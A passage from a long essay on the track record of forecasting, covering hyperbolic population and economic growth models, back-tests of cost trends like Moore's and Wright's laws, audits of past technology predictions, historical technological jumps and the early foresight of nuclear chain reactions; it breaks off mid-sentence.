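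In a simple version of the model, technology A grows at a rate proportional to the population P, say gP. Output is A·P^α, with α below 1 because land is fixed and each extra farmer adds less than the one before. Whenever income per person rises above subsistence, people have more surviving children until it is back at subsistence. Income per person is A·P^(α−1), so if this stays constant, population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. The growth rate of population is therefore

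(dP/dt)/P = gP/(1 − α).

This is the hyperbolic equation with k = 1, almost exactly the value from the 1960 fit. Kremer also had evidence that didn't depend on the shape of the curve. Among societies that couldn't exchange technology, those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth.

The model helps explain what went wrong after 1960. Its feedback requires people to have more children as their incomes rise, and they stopped doing so. Births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites. One explanation, from the economist Oded Galor, is that advancing technology made education more valuable, so parents chose to have fewer children and invest more in each. If so, technology first drove the feedback and later stopped it. Families ended up close to the size that von Foerster's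 team had recommended, mostly without the "peoplo-stat", the population-control mechanism the team had proposed.

The model fit two thousand years of data well, but that fit gave forecasters no reason to expect birth rates to fall worldwide. Almost everyone was poor for nearly all of that period, so the data contained very little about how people behave when they aren't. More observations from poor societies would have made the curve look more reliable without improving the forecast. The useful evidence came from the countries that industrialized first, where demographers had already seen birth rates fall. Someone reasoning about causes could have taken that as a clue that the rest of the world would follow, but could not have used it to predict when.

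Yakovenko, a physicist, has refitted the curve with modern data. He plotted 1/N, where N is world population, which turns a hyperbola with k = 1 into a straight line falling to zero. The data follow such a line only from about 1700 to 2000, and the line reaches zero, meaning infinite population, in 2030. A much slower curve fits the data before 1700 and would reach infinity in 3130. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

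This casts doubt on the 1960 paper's claim that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The three rulers would have needed an equation that its authors chose after seeing the data up to 1958, when most of the acceleration had already happened, so the claim is not a true back-test. Yakovenko's fit to the earlier data misses 2026 by about 1,100 years.

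Yakovenko also adjusted the formula to match the slowdown since 2000. In the new version, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The fall is steep because the formula is symmetric, so population declines after the peak as fast as it grew before it. The peak already looks too low. The population was 8.06 billion in 2023 and, growing by about 70 million a year, would have passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025.

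### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted his growth modes to economic output instead of population. His data came mostly from DeLong (1998), who had estimated world output back to a million years ago by assuming a link between population growth and income. DeLong had also multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by four, "somewhat arbitrarily", to allow for new kinds of goods. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures, which gave him 54 data points going back two million years.

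He then had to decide how one mode gives way to the next. The simplest method is to add them up. A small farming economy grows inside a large foraging one, and because it grows faster it eventually outweighs it. Hanson also tried a more flexible formula,

C = (x^p + y^p)^(1/p),

where x and y are the old and new modes. With p = 1 this is the plain sum. A larger p makes the switch more abrupt and a smaller one makes it more gradual. The best fit had an abrupt switch to farming (p = 2.4) and a very gradual one to industry (p = 0.094).

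To project the next mode, he looked at how many times faster each mode had been than the one before and applied the same ratios to the current mode. In the flexible version, the doubling time fell from 909 years under farming to 6.3 years under industry, a factor of about 144. Another speed-up of that size would bring it down to 2.3 weeks. The two versions compare as follows:

| | Plain sum | Flexible formula |
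|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Doubling time, hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Doubling time, farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Doubling time, unnamed mode | 58 years | none |
| Doubling time, industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next doubling time | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
| Date of next transition | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 | 1976, 1996 or 2072 |

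The plain sum and the flexible formula fit the past about equally well, but the plain sum allows the next doubling time to be as long as four years, while the flexible formula puts it at about two weeks. The difference comes mainly from the Industrial Revolution, which the plain sum splits into two smaller speed-ups and the flexible formula treats as a single large one. Hanson preferred the flexible formula, partly because he found it hard to say what the mode with the 58-year doubling time was, and he called its result "a remarkably precise estimate". A few years earlier, in the June 1998 mailing-list message announcing the work, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), he had given a range of one month to four years.

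The close agreement among the three ratios is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of them compares the growth of the hunting economy with the growth of animal brains over the previous 550 million years. Hanson acknowledged that brain size isn't obviously comparable with world output. Without that ratio, the projection rests on two transitions. Three of the dates in the table had passed by the time he revised the paper in 2000. When he measured the length of a mode in another way, he got different dates, between 2067 and 2120.

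Hanson tested the models by using only data up to 1900 to predict growth in the twentieth century. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold, although he already knew how the century had gone when he chose the form of the model. The flexible formula predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the full arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the models were better at estimating growth rates than dates.

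The years since then provide a fairer test, and the flexible formula did worse again. Its fitted values imply that world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, while the plain sum implies about 2.4-fold. According to the figures in Roodman's essay for Open Philanthropy, output actually doubled, or grew about 2.3-fold if one keeps adding DeLong's allowance for new goods at the same yearly rate. The flexible formula also implies that growth will keep speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years, and there is no sign of this yet. The flexible formula, which is behind the two-week projection, therefore did worse in both tests despite its slightly better fit.

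### Adding randomness

Roodman wanted to know whether a single accelerating curve could account for economic history if one allowed for accidents such as plagues and wars. In simplified form, his model is

growth rate of output = s·Y^B + δ + random shocks,

where Y is world output, s is a constant and δ covers things wearing out or being forgotten. B does the same job as 1/k in the 1960 formula. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if it is above zero, growth tends to accelerate towards infinity. The shocks carry forward, so a plague can delay everything that comes after it and an early invention can snowball. In the simulations he ran for the essay, one history exploded by 3000 BC, while some others still hadn't by AD 5000.

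The theoretical case for such a model is stronger than one might expect. If an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills over a generation, its output doubles, as if a second copy of the economy had been added. If it also doubles its technology, it gets twice as much out of the same inputs, so output quadruples. It then has four times as much to invest. Each input, including technology, grew from 1 unit to 2 in the first generation and grows from 2 to 6 in the second, so output rises from 4 to 36. Standard growth models avoid this explosion by assuming that technology and the labor force grow at fixed rates, whatever the economy does. As Roodman says, acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth. But the richest countries have grown steadily. Income per person in the United States, for example, has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820.

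Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Half of the simulated futures reached infinity by 2047, and the chance of never reaching it was about one in 10⁶⁹. That is more certainty than anyone should have about the economy, and it depends on the equation being right, as do the 5.5 years in the 1960 forecast. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than economists usually assume and could boom or collapse, not as a literal prediction. When he let economic activity use up natural resources in one simulation, the explosion turned into a crash.

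The date ranged from 2041 to 2060 across different versions of the output series. Using population alone moved it to 2175, because birth rates have fallen. The model fit income per person so poorly that the typical simulated history exploded before 6600 BC.

Stopping the data early also had a large effect. When Roodman used his preferred series only up to 2000, the median date for the explosion was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved it to 2047. The predicted explosion was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019. DeLong's figures up to 2000 gave a date of 2022, which has already passed.

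Roodman then tested how well the model would have predicted the past. With all the data included, the model seems to fit very well, with actual output mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. But when he fitted it only to data up to 1700 and ran it forward, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. The next two data points, 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th percentile, even when the model was fitted to all the earlier data, which makes the 1820 result less likely to be bad luck. Since about 1960, output has been lower than the model would predict. The model therefore missed the two big changes in growth during the period with decent data, the Industrial Revolution and the slowdown of the last few decades. To his credit, Roodman designed the test and reported these failures himself.

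### The trouble with the ancient data

A model like this also depends on knowing how many people were alive in 5000 BC. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) reports that, as far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that we know very little about growth rates before modern times, and that a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as thousands of years of acceleration.

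Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show a steady acceleration. The economist Charles Jones lists Kremer's series in the data for *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999). Population roughly doubles every thousand years from 4000 BC to 1000 BC, rising from 7 million to 14, 27 and then 50 million, which is close to exponential growth. It then doubles in only 500 years, to 100 million in 500 BC, but in the first thousand years AD it rises only from 170 to 265 million. When Garfinkel fitted a curve to the data up to 1700, the plausible range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, so those data are consistent with exponential growth.

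Roodman had checked how much errors in the old figures would affect his forecast. Raising or lowering the figures by as much as historians' stated uncertainty, with the biggest changes to the oldest, moved his median date only to 2043 or 2050. This check addresses the possibility that the ancient estimates are all too high or all too low, but not Garfinkel's main worry that we don't know the shape of the curve between them.

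Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong claim, that the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy (B = 1), as in Kremer's model. Any B above zero eventually leads to infinity, and Roodman's own estimate was far below 1. He also objected that Garfinkel hadn't stated how large and how regular the random errors should be, which is necessary to judge which of two models fits better. He granted that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, since his own model had failed to account for the Industrial Revolution.

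Christiano also defended continuous acceleration in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too unreliable to use, but said that discarding them also removes some of the best evidence against acceleration, because growth in those centuries was slower than a hyperbola would suggest. A model with three separate exponentials has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better, but it fits the period since 1500 badly. Garfinkel answered that a change from farming to industry could easily take a few centuries, and that growth during the change need not look like a sum of exponentials. This is a fair answer, but it makes the one-off jump harder to test, since almost any pattern of growth between 1500 and 1900 would fit it.

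It is unclear how much the dispute matters for forecasting. *A note on historical economic growth* argues that even if growth came in separate modes, there would still be a good chance of explosive growth this century, because another mode could follow this one. Hanson's projection, which uses modes, is even more dramatic than Roodman's. But if the Industrial Revolution was a one-off event with its own causes, the next jump would also need a cause, and fitting a curve to past data can't identify one. Roodman's candidate is AI, which might restart the feedback by letting an economy turn income into researchers without waiting for the population to grow.

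## Scored records of ordinary technology forecasts

Forecasts of individual technologies can be tested far more often than models of the world economy, which has only one history. Researchers have back-tested thousands of forecasts of what particular goods would cost, and others have checked which predictions in old books and reports came true. Sudden jumps are rare in these records, so the records mostly measure how well people forecast ordinary progress.

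### Moore's law and Wright's law

Forecasters now apply Moore's law to much more than computer chips. In its general form, the cost of a technology changes by a fixed percentage every year:

p = p₀e^(μt),

where p₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper.

Wright's law relates cost to experience instead of time. In 1936 Theodore Wright described how airplanes became cheaper to build as factories made more of them. Wright's explanation, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), was that workers gained experience and got better tools. He considered only better ways of making a fixed design, which leaves out the new designs that one would expect to cause most jumps. Later researchers applied the law more broadly, in the form

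cost = c·x^(−b),

where x is the total number of units ever made, c is the cost of the first one, and b determines how fast the cost falls. Every doubling of x cuts the cost by the same percentage.

Suppose a company has made 1,000 batteries, the latest one cost $100, and each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20% (so b is about 0.32). The 2,000th battery will cost $80, the 4,000th $64 and the 8,000th about $51. To predict when a battery will cost $51, the forecaster also has to predict production. If the total grows by 25% a year, it doubles about every three years, and the cost falls by 7% a year. If it grows by 50% a year, the cost falls by 12%. As long as production keeps growing at the same rate, Wright's law therefore gives the same forecast as Moore's law. The forecasts differ when production speeds up or slows down, for instance because a government starts buying batteries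 in bulk.

Wright's law seems more causal than Moore's law, although lower prices also increase sales, so some of the causation may run the other way. Its forecasts have been only slightly better, however. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues back-tested both laws and several rivals on dozens of technologies. Wright's law made the best forecasts, with Moore's law "not far behind", according to their abstract as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly better. When one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

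### Thousands of forecasts from the past

The most informative back-test is Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, industrial chemicals, beer and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For each technology, they used six years of costs up to a past date to forecast costs in the years that followed. They repeated this for every possible starting date, which produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

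Their method was simple. They took the average yearly change over the six years and extended it from the latest cost. They chose this over a best-fitting line through all six points because such a line treats every departure from it as temporary. If a shortage has just raised a price, their forecast starts from the higher price. On average, this was more accurate than the fitted line, especially for the next few years.

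The average squared error should then grow roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m,

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ represents new shocks, which pile up over time. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend, which does more damage the further one extends it. With six years of data, m is 5, and the formula gives 1.2 for one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. Taking square roots, a twenty-year forecast will typically miss by about nine times as much as a one-year forecast.

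The actual errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could account for this by assuming that good and bad years tend to come in runs. For a chemical whose cost typically strays from its trend by 7% a year, their adjusted formula implies that a twenty-year forecast would typically miss by a factor of about two and a half. That is a large error, but it assumes a forecast based on only six years of data, and using more years made the forecasts more accurate.

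Some of the 53 records contain breaks in the trend. The method cannot predict these breaks, so they appear as forecast errors, but they were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. Farmer and Lafond also checked whether very large errors, which frequent breaks might cause, were more common than their model predicted, and found little evidence that they were.

This result probably understates how often trends break. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies for lack of clear improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. They made that decision using the complete records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. A technology that got cheaper for ten years and then stopped might fail their test and be dropped. They also chose technologies mainly because cost records were available, and a technology that has only just appeared has none. They report that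 leaving out various data did not change the basic results, but that check cannot show the effect of technologies that were never in the collection.

Fast-moving technologies were also much harder to forecast than slow ones. The cost of milk in the United States fell by about 2% a year and rarely strayed far from that rate, while DNA sequencing improved fastest and had by far the largest swings. Across the sample, the size of the yearly swings rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement.

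### Solar power and the experts

Solar panels are the standard example of a trend that continued. A watt of capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, and $0.82 in 2013. From 1980 the cost fell by about 10% a year. Farmer and Lafond extended that trend to 2030 without using any information about silicon, factories or subsidies. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

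Specialists have often forecast technology costs less accurately than simple formulas. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) studied six energy technologies for which they had both recorded costs and "expert elicitations", in which specialists give a range of likely future costs. They compared these with the forecasts that Moore's and Wright's laws would have given from the same kind of starting point, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. The formulas' middle estimates were closer, and their ranges were more likely to include the true cost. The experts' ranges for 2030 were also generally narrower than the formulas', so the experts seem to have been overconfident as well as less accurate. But nearly all the technologies improved faster than either method had predicted.

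Fear of embarrassment may be part of the problem. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar power had fallen that much. An 80% fall in ten years is about 15% a year. Extending the trend of 10% a year would have predicted a fall of about 65%, which would still have sounded rash even though it was too cautious.

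A detailed energy scenario needs a cost for solar power in every future year. A scenario that starts from a cautious cost estimate can predict far too little solar power, even if its assumptions about power grids, fuel prices and government policy are carefully reasoned. Many published scenarios made this mistake. Experts can also underestimate costs. According to a study that Farmer and Lafond cite, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

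Still, this comparison favors formulas, because they can only be tested on technologies with years of recorded costs. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary of the study by Meng and colleagues, notes that experts are often the only source for emerging technologies, and that the formulas assume past rates of change are the best guide to future ones. Results from six established technologies therefore don't show whether experts or formulas would better forecast a technology that doesn't exist yet. Cost also doesn't determine how quickly people adopt a technology. Quartz adds that the adoption of renewable energy lagged behind the fall in its cost because of politics and opposition from established energy companies.

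### Grading old predictions

Most long-range forecasts are predictions that something will exist or be common by a certain year, rather than predictions of a measured cost. A person has to decide later whether they were right.

In 1967 Herman Kahn, whom some call a father of scenario analysis, and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale ("Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of "Okay" or better, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Satellite broadcasts to homes and the business use of computers were rated highest, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives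 were among the lowest.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker than a 90–95% success rate, but thought they did not. They also printed a list of "less likely" innovations, described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the forecasts on the main list were more likely than that. If so, they were extremely overconfident.

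This failure is little evidence against scenarios, despite Kahn's reputation for them, because the list consists of separate one-line predictions, not sequences of events. At least some of the trouble came from extending trends, as the economist John Kay argues in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). Projecting forward the pace of progress up to 1966 would have led you to expect far more than happened in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living, and too little only in electronics. According to Kay, Kahn's Hudson Institute made this kind of projection.

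About 80% of the list's forecasts about computers and communication passed, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright suggested that accurate long-term forecasts were possible in computing because it already had sustained trends of rising performance and falling cost in 1967. This agrees with the cost back-tests. Because of the difference between fields, an overall hit rate depends heavily on how many of the predictions are about computers.

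### Why the hit rates differ so much

Two audits of long-range forecasts found success rates of 14% and 76%. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) reported the lower rate in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon from the predicted date. By that rule, about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those for eleven years or more. Events came earlier than predicted as often as they came later.

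The high figure, an average score of 0.76, comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti took 81 predictions about land warfare in 2020 from publications of the 1990s, including a magazine article, military reports and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists then scored the predictions, with partial credit allowed. A prediction counted as entirely right if, by 2020, any country had a system that had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally.

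Kott and Perconti describe their result as far higher than that of Fye and colleagues, but much of the gap may come from the scoring rules. Under the 30% rule used by Fye's team, a weapon predicted in 1996 for 2020, 24 years ahead, has to arrive between about 2013 and 2027. If it arrived in 2005, Fye's team would count a miss, while Kott and Perconti would count a complete success. The military list also pools forecasters who disagree, which guarantees some hits. For example, it includes nearly opposite predictions that laser weapons would not be available on vehicles or aircraft and that an aircraft's laser would be able to destroy other aircraft.

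The military predictions were also more accurate about information technology than about hardware. Those about sensors, communications, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. The follow-up paper, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), puts the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition. The most generous definition in the original study gives 89%, because it also credits forecasts of things that don't exist yet but that researchers are still making progress on.

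A third audit of this sort, which Kott and Perconti cite, has an unusually clear baseline. In 1981 some forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right. Someone guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably had some skill, but not necessarily much.

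### Strict and lenient graders

The programmer Dan Luu reviewed predictions by the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to see which methods had worked, and gave credit only for predictions that had come true as written. Ray Kurzweil, who has claimed an 86% success rate, got 4 out of 59 right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right in the part of his 1997 book that Luu read, and the business author Patrick Dixon got 10%. Most of the others had made predictions too vague or too far in the future to score.

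Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy judged futurists much more favorably. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to check old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky explains on the blog Cold Takes that the three writers had thought seriously about developments somewhat like AI and were not famous merely for having been right. Arb sorted their predictions into clearly right, clearly wrong, and ambiguous or nearly right. Karnofsky left the last group out of the success rates and thought the record was fine.

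Luu objects that near misses should count as failures. If a writer had four clear hits, three near misses and three clear failures, leaving out the near misses would give a success rate of 57%, and counting them as failures would give 40%. Luu also found that Arb had given full credit for statements that could hardly be wrong, such as one that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well" be put to full use. Even so, Luu agrees that the three novelists did significantly better than the professional futurists.

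Luu and Karnofsky also disagree about Kurzweil. Volunteers had rated 105 of his predictions for 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Karnofsky reported that 12% were true, but that was the share of individual ratings that were "true". Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only three of the 105 rounded to "true", while 32 rounded to "false". Luu is right that pooling the ratings is misleading, because the volunteers chose which predictions to rate, so predictions with more ratings count more. But averaging is harsh. If three people rate a prediction 1 and one rates it 5, the average is 2, and the prediction isn't counted as true. By either method, Kurzweil's record is far below 86%.

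### Curves that worked and curves that didn't

Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods produced more accurate forecasts than qualitative ones. Luu, however, blames much of the futurists' failure on their habit of extending exponential curves. These findings seem to conflict, because extending a curve is a quantitative method.

One reason is that some of the futurists' curves didn't match the data. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year and would be growing by more than a year every year within a decade, so that the average person's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. Luu found that life expectancy in the United States was growing by about 0.2 years a year, and that this growth was tending to slow. Extending the real figures would have produced a much better prediction.

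The futurists also made wrong predictions from curves that were roughly right. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to get cheaper, and concluded that by 2005 people would have a large number of them at home. But people had little use for so many lines, especially once they had mobile phones. The cost back-tests don't involve predicting how people will respond to a price.

Luu found better records among people who knew their subject well. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9 on predictions about the software industry. Microsoft's internal memos from the 1990s were impressively accurate about the importance of the web browser, but they contain too few dates to be scored. Luu chose these examples from memory because they had seemed accurate, and admits that this may bias the comparison. Most of Yegge's predictions also covered only the next five to ten years. The economist Bryan Caplan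 reports winning all 23 of his bets, but he mostly bet against other people's wild claims. As Luu notes, someone using Caplan's approach would not predict a big change until it was already very likely.

The finding by Fye and colleagues has a similar weakness. People tend to use equations where they have good data, and things with good data may be easier to predict by any method. Of the nine forecast features Fye and colleagues examined, only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference, but they did not compare methods on the same questions. Meng and colleagues did, so their much smaller study is better evidence that the formulas themselves contribute to accuracy.

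Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for better evidence and concluded that it is hard to learn much from old forecasts. Muehlhauser commissioned a new audit from a member of Fye's team, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which set out to check at least 400 of them, but found its results hard to learn from as well. Some of the forecasts were precise, such as one from 1980 that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, which was about 4% too high. Others were vague, such as one from 1964 that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available by 2000, which could mean a single vaccine against everything or just that most people would get several vaccines. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and hardly anyone had recorded what a simple trend line or a poll of educated people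 would have predicted at the time, so a hit rate of 45% could be either excellent or poor.

Kott and Perconti acknowledge that their study did not count technologies that arrived without anyone on their list having predicted them. This is the most serious gap for sharp breaks, because an audit that starts from a list of predictions can reveal false alarms but not surprises. Finding surprises requires starting from the technologies that did jump and looking for people who predicted the jump.

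## Historical jumps in technology and who foresaw them

AI Impacts compiled the largest collection of technological jumps. It examined 37 trends (38 by another of its counts) and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). Another 53 events brought smaller jumps, or departed from trends too unclear for the departure to be very surprising.

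The ten include nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the first two Atlantic telegraph cables and a ceramic that superconducts at an unusually high temperature. They also include an Egyptian pyramid, the George Washington Bridge, the steamship Great Eastern and the Paris Gun, which the Germans used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War. A jump by this measure is not the same as an important invention. The Great Eastern lost money for years, and the Paris Gun served mainly to frighten Parisians. Penicillin isn't on the list, because AI Impacts found no jump in American syphilis cases or deaths when it arrived.

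### How the study measured jumps

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of possible jumps in technology by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. The researchers then looked for measures that had usable data and seemed likely to contain a jump. They left about fifty of the suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

For each record, they judged whether progress up to then looked linear or exponential, and when the current trend had begun. They used the average rate from the start of that trend to the latest record instead of fitting a line through all the points. They adopted a faster trend after two big jumps in a row, but not after one.

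The Atlantic telegraph cable of 1858 shows how much depends on these judgments. Until then, messages crossed the ocean by ship, so the earlier trend is a record of ship speeds. In the data behind AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, the fastest ship averaged 10.98 knots in 1841 and 14.15 knots in 1856, a gain of about 0.211 knots a year. The cable carried a 140-character message at an effective speed of 455 knots. On a linear trend, the jump is

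(455 − 14.15) / 0.211 − 2 ≈ 2,085 years.

On an exponential trend, ship speeds were growing by about 1.7% a year and would have reached 455 knots in 205 years, so the jump represents only about 203 years of progress. That still counts as large, but it is a tenth of the size.

Message length also matters, and the researchers chose 140 characters "somewhat arbitrarily". The cable took more than sixteen hours to transmit a 98-word greeting from Queen Victoria. Grace calculates that, at that rate, a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable also failed after six weeks, and a lasting one took another eight years.

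The people who laid the transatlantic telegraph cable foresaw it, since telegraphs already worked on land and they were trying to run one under the sea. Nobody could have foreseen it by extending a graph of ship speeds. But the people who laid it were poor judges of when it would work, as several failed attempts showed. Grace suspects that the persistence of one promoter, Cyrus Field, may have changed the date by years.

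### How often technologies jump

About 32% of the trends AI Impacts studied contained at least one large, clear jump. This share can't serve as a base rate because the researchers went looking for jumps, and AI Impacts treats it as a loose upper bound. The yearly rate of such jumps was about 0.1% per trend.

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. Sempere read up on each one and judged that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50 technologies, or 24%, seemed to have made big jumps, and this figure later came up in the discussion between Yudkowsky, Shah and others. Sempere guessed that a third of these twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving four in 50, or 8%.

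That one-third figure came from AI Impacts' 32%. A member of the AI Impacts team objected in the comments that the 32% describes trends that had already passed several rounds of screening. Eight of Sempere's technologies also appeared in AI Impacts' study, which had found large, clear jumps in three of them. Sempere replied that three out of eight is about what one would expect from a true rate of 32%, and that eight cases are too few to say more.

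Sempere measured how long the technologies that jumped took to do so, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. The average was 88 years, which implies a chance of roughly 1% a year for a technology that jumps at all. If only about a tenth of technologies ever jump, the yearly chance for an arbitrary one is about 0.1%, the same as AI Impacts' figure. At that rate, someone following 50 technologies would expect a large jump in one of them about every 20 years, but couldn't tell from the rate which one it would be.

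Sempere acknowledged that these estimates rest on quick judgments by one person who was interested in jumps. Another reader doubted that they were worth making, and argued that with enough digging someone can find a smooth graph behind almost anything, though to the Aztecs large ships did not develop gradually. But a forecaster who says that a particular technology will jump still needs some idea of how often such claims would be true by chance, and the best available estimate is between 8% and 24% over a technology's lifetime.

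Jumps also tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate had changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who missed a jump should expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old trend.

### Nuclear weapons

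The power of the best explosives, by weight, increased less than fourfold between about the year 800 and 1942. If that growth had continued exponentially, explosives would have matched the atomic bombs of 1945 in about the year 8750.

H. G. Wells did much better in 1914 with a concrete scenario, the novel *The World Set Free*. In it, scientists learn to release atomic energy in 1933, and "atomic bombs" destroy the world's great cities in a 1956 war. Both dates were good guesses. But Wells had no workable mechanism. He knew only that radioactive atoms contain a great deal of energy, and his bombs keep exploding for years.

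In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". His argument was causal. Physicists were splitting atoms by firing particles at them, most of the particles missed, and the process used far more energy than it released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London who had read H. G. Wells, saw a report of Rutherford's remarks and thought of a way around the difficulty. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, those two could strike two more atoms, and the reaction would continue by itself.

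Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, later published a study by Grace of how accurate his predictions were. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), he was right that a chain reaction could work, that a bomb based on one would be thousands of times more powerful than existing explosives, and that such weapons might matter in the conflict with Germany.

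He didn't know which element would work, though. He tried several without success and had nearly given up by December 1938, when he wrote to the British Admiralty that there was no longer any point in maintaining the patent. That same month, Otto Hahn discovered in Berlin that neutrons could split uranium. Once physicists knew this, a chain reaction was easy to foresee. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that only two people had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the previous six years, but three more did within about a week of hearing Hahn's news.

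The forecast became precise in early 1940, when two refugee physicists in Birmingham estimated how much uranium a bomb would need. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, considered uranium-235, a rare form of the metal that splits easily. A neutron inside a lump of it either hits a nucleus or escapes through the surface. In a large enough lump, hits produce new neutrons faster than the old ones escape. The average distance a neutron travels before a hit is

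λ = 1 / (nσ),

where n is the number of nuclei per cubic centimeter and σ, the "cross-section", measures how big a target each nucleus presents. For σ they assumed 10⁻²³ square centimeters, which made λ 2.6 centimeters. They calculated that the smallest explosive sphere would have a radius of 0.8λ, or 2.1 centimeters, and a mass of 600 grams.

They also had to show that the uranium would explode instead of melting. A kilogram contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei, so a single neutron has to multiply by a factor of e (about 2.7) about 56 times to split them all. In earlier designs, water slowed the neutrons down, and each multiplication took at least a ten-thousandth of a second. The whole reaction would take more than five thousandths of a second, but the uranium would blow itself apart in a fiftieth of that time. With fast neutrons in pure uranium-235, each multiplication takes four billionths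 of a second, and the reaction finishes in less than a millionth of a second.

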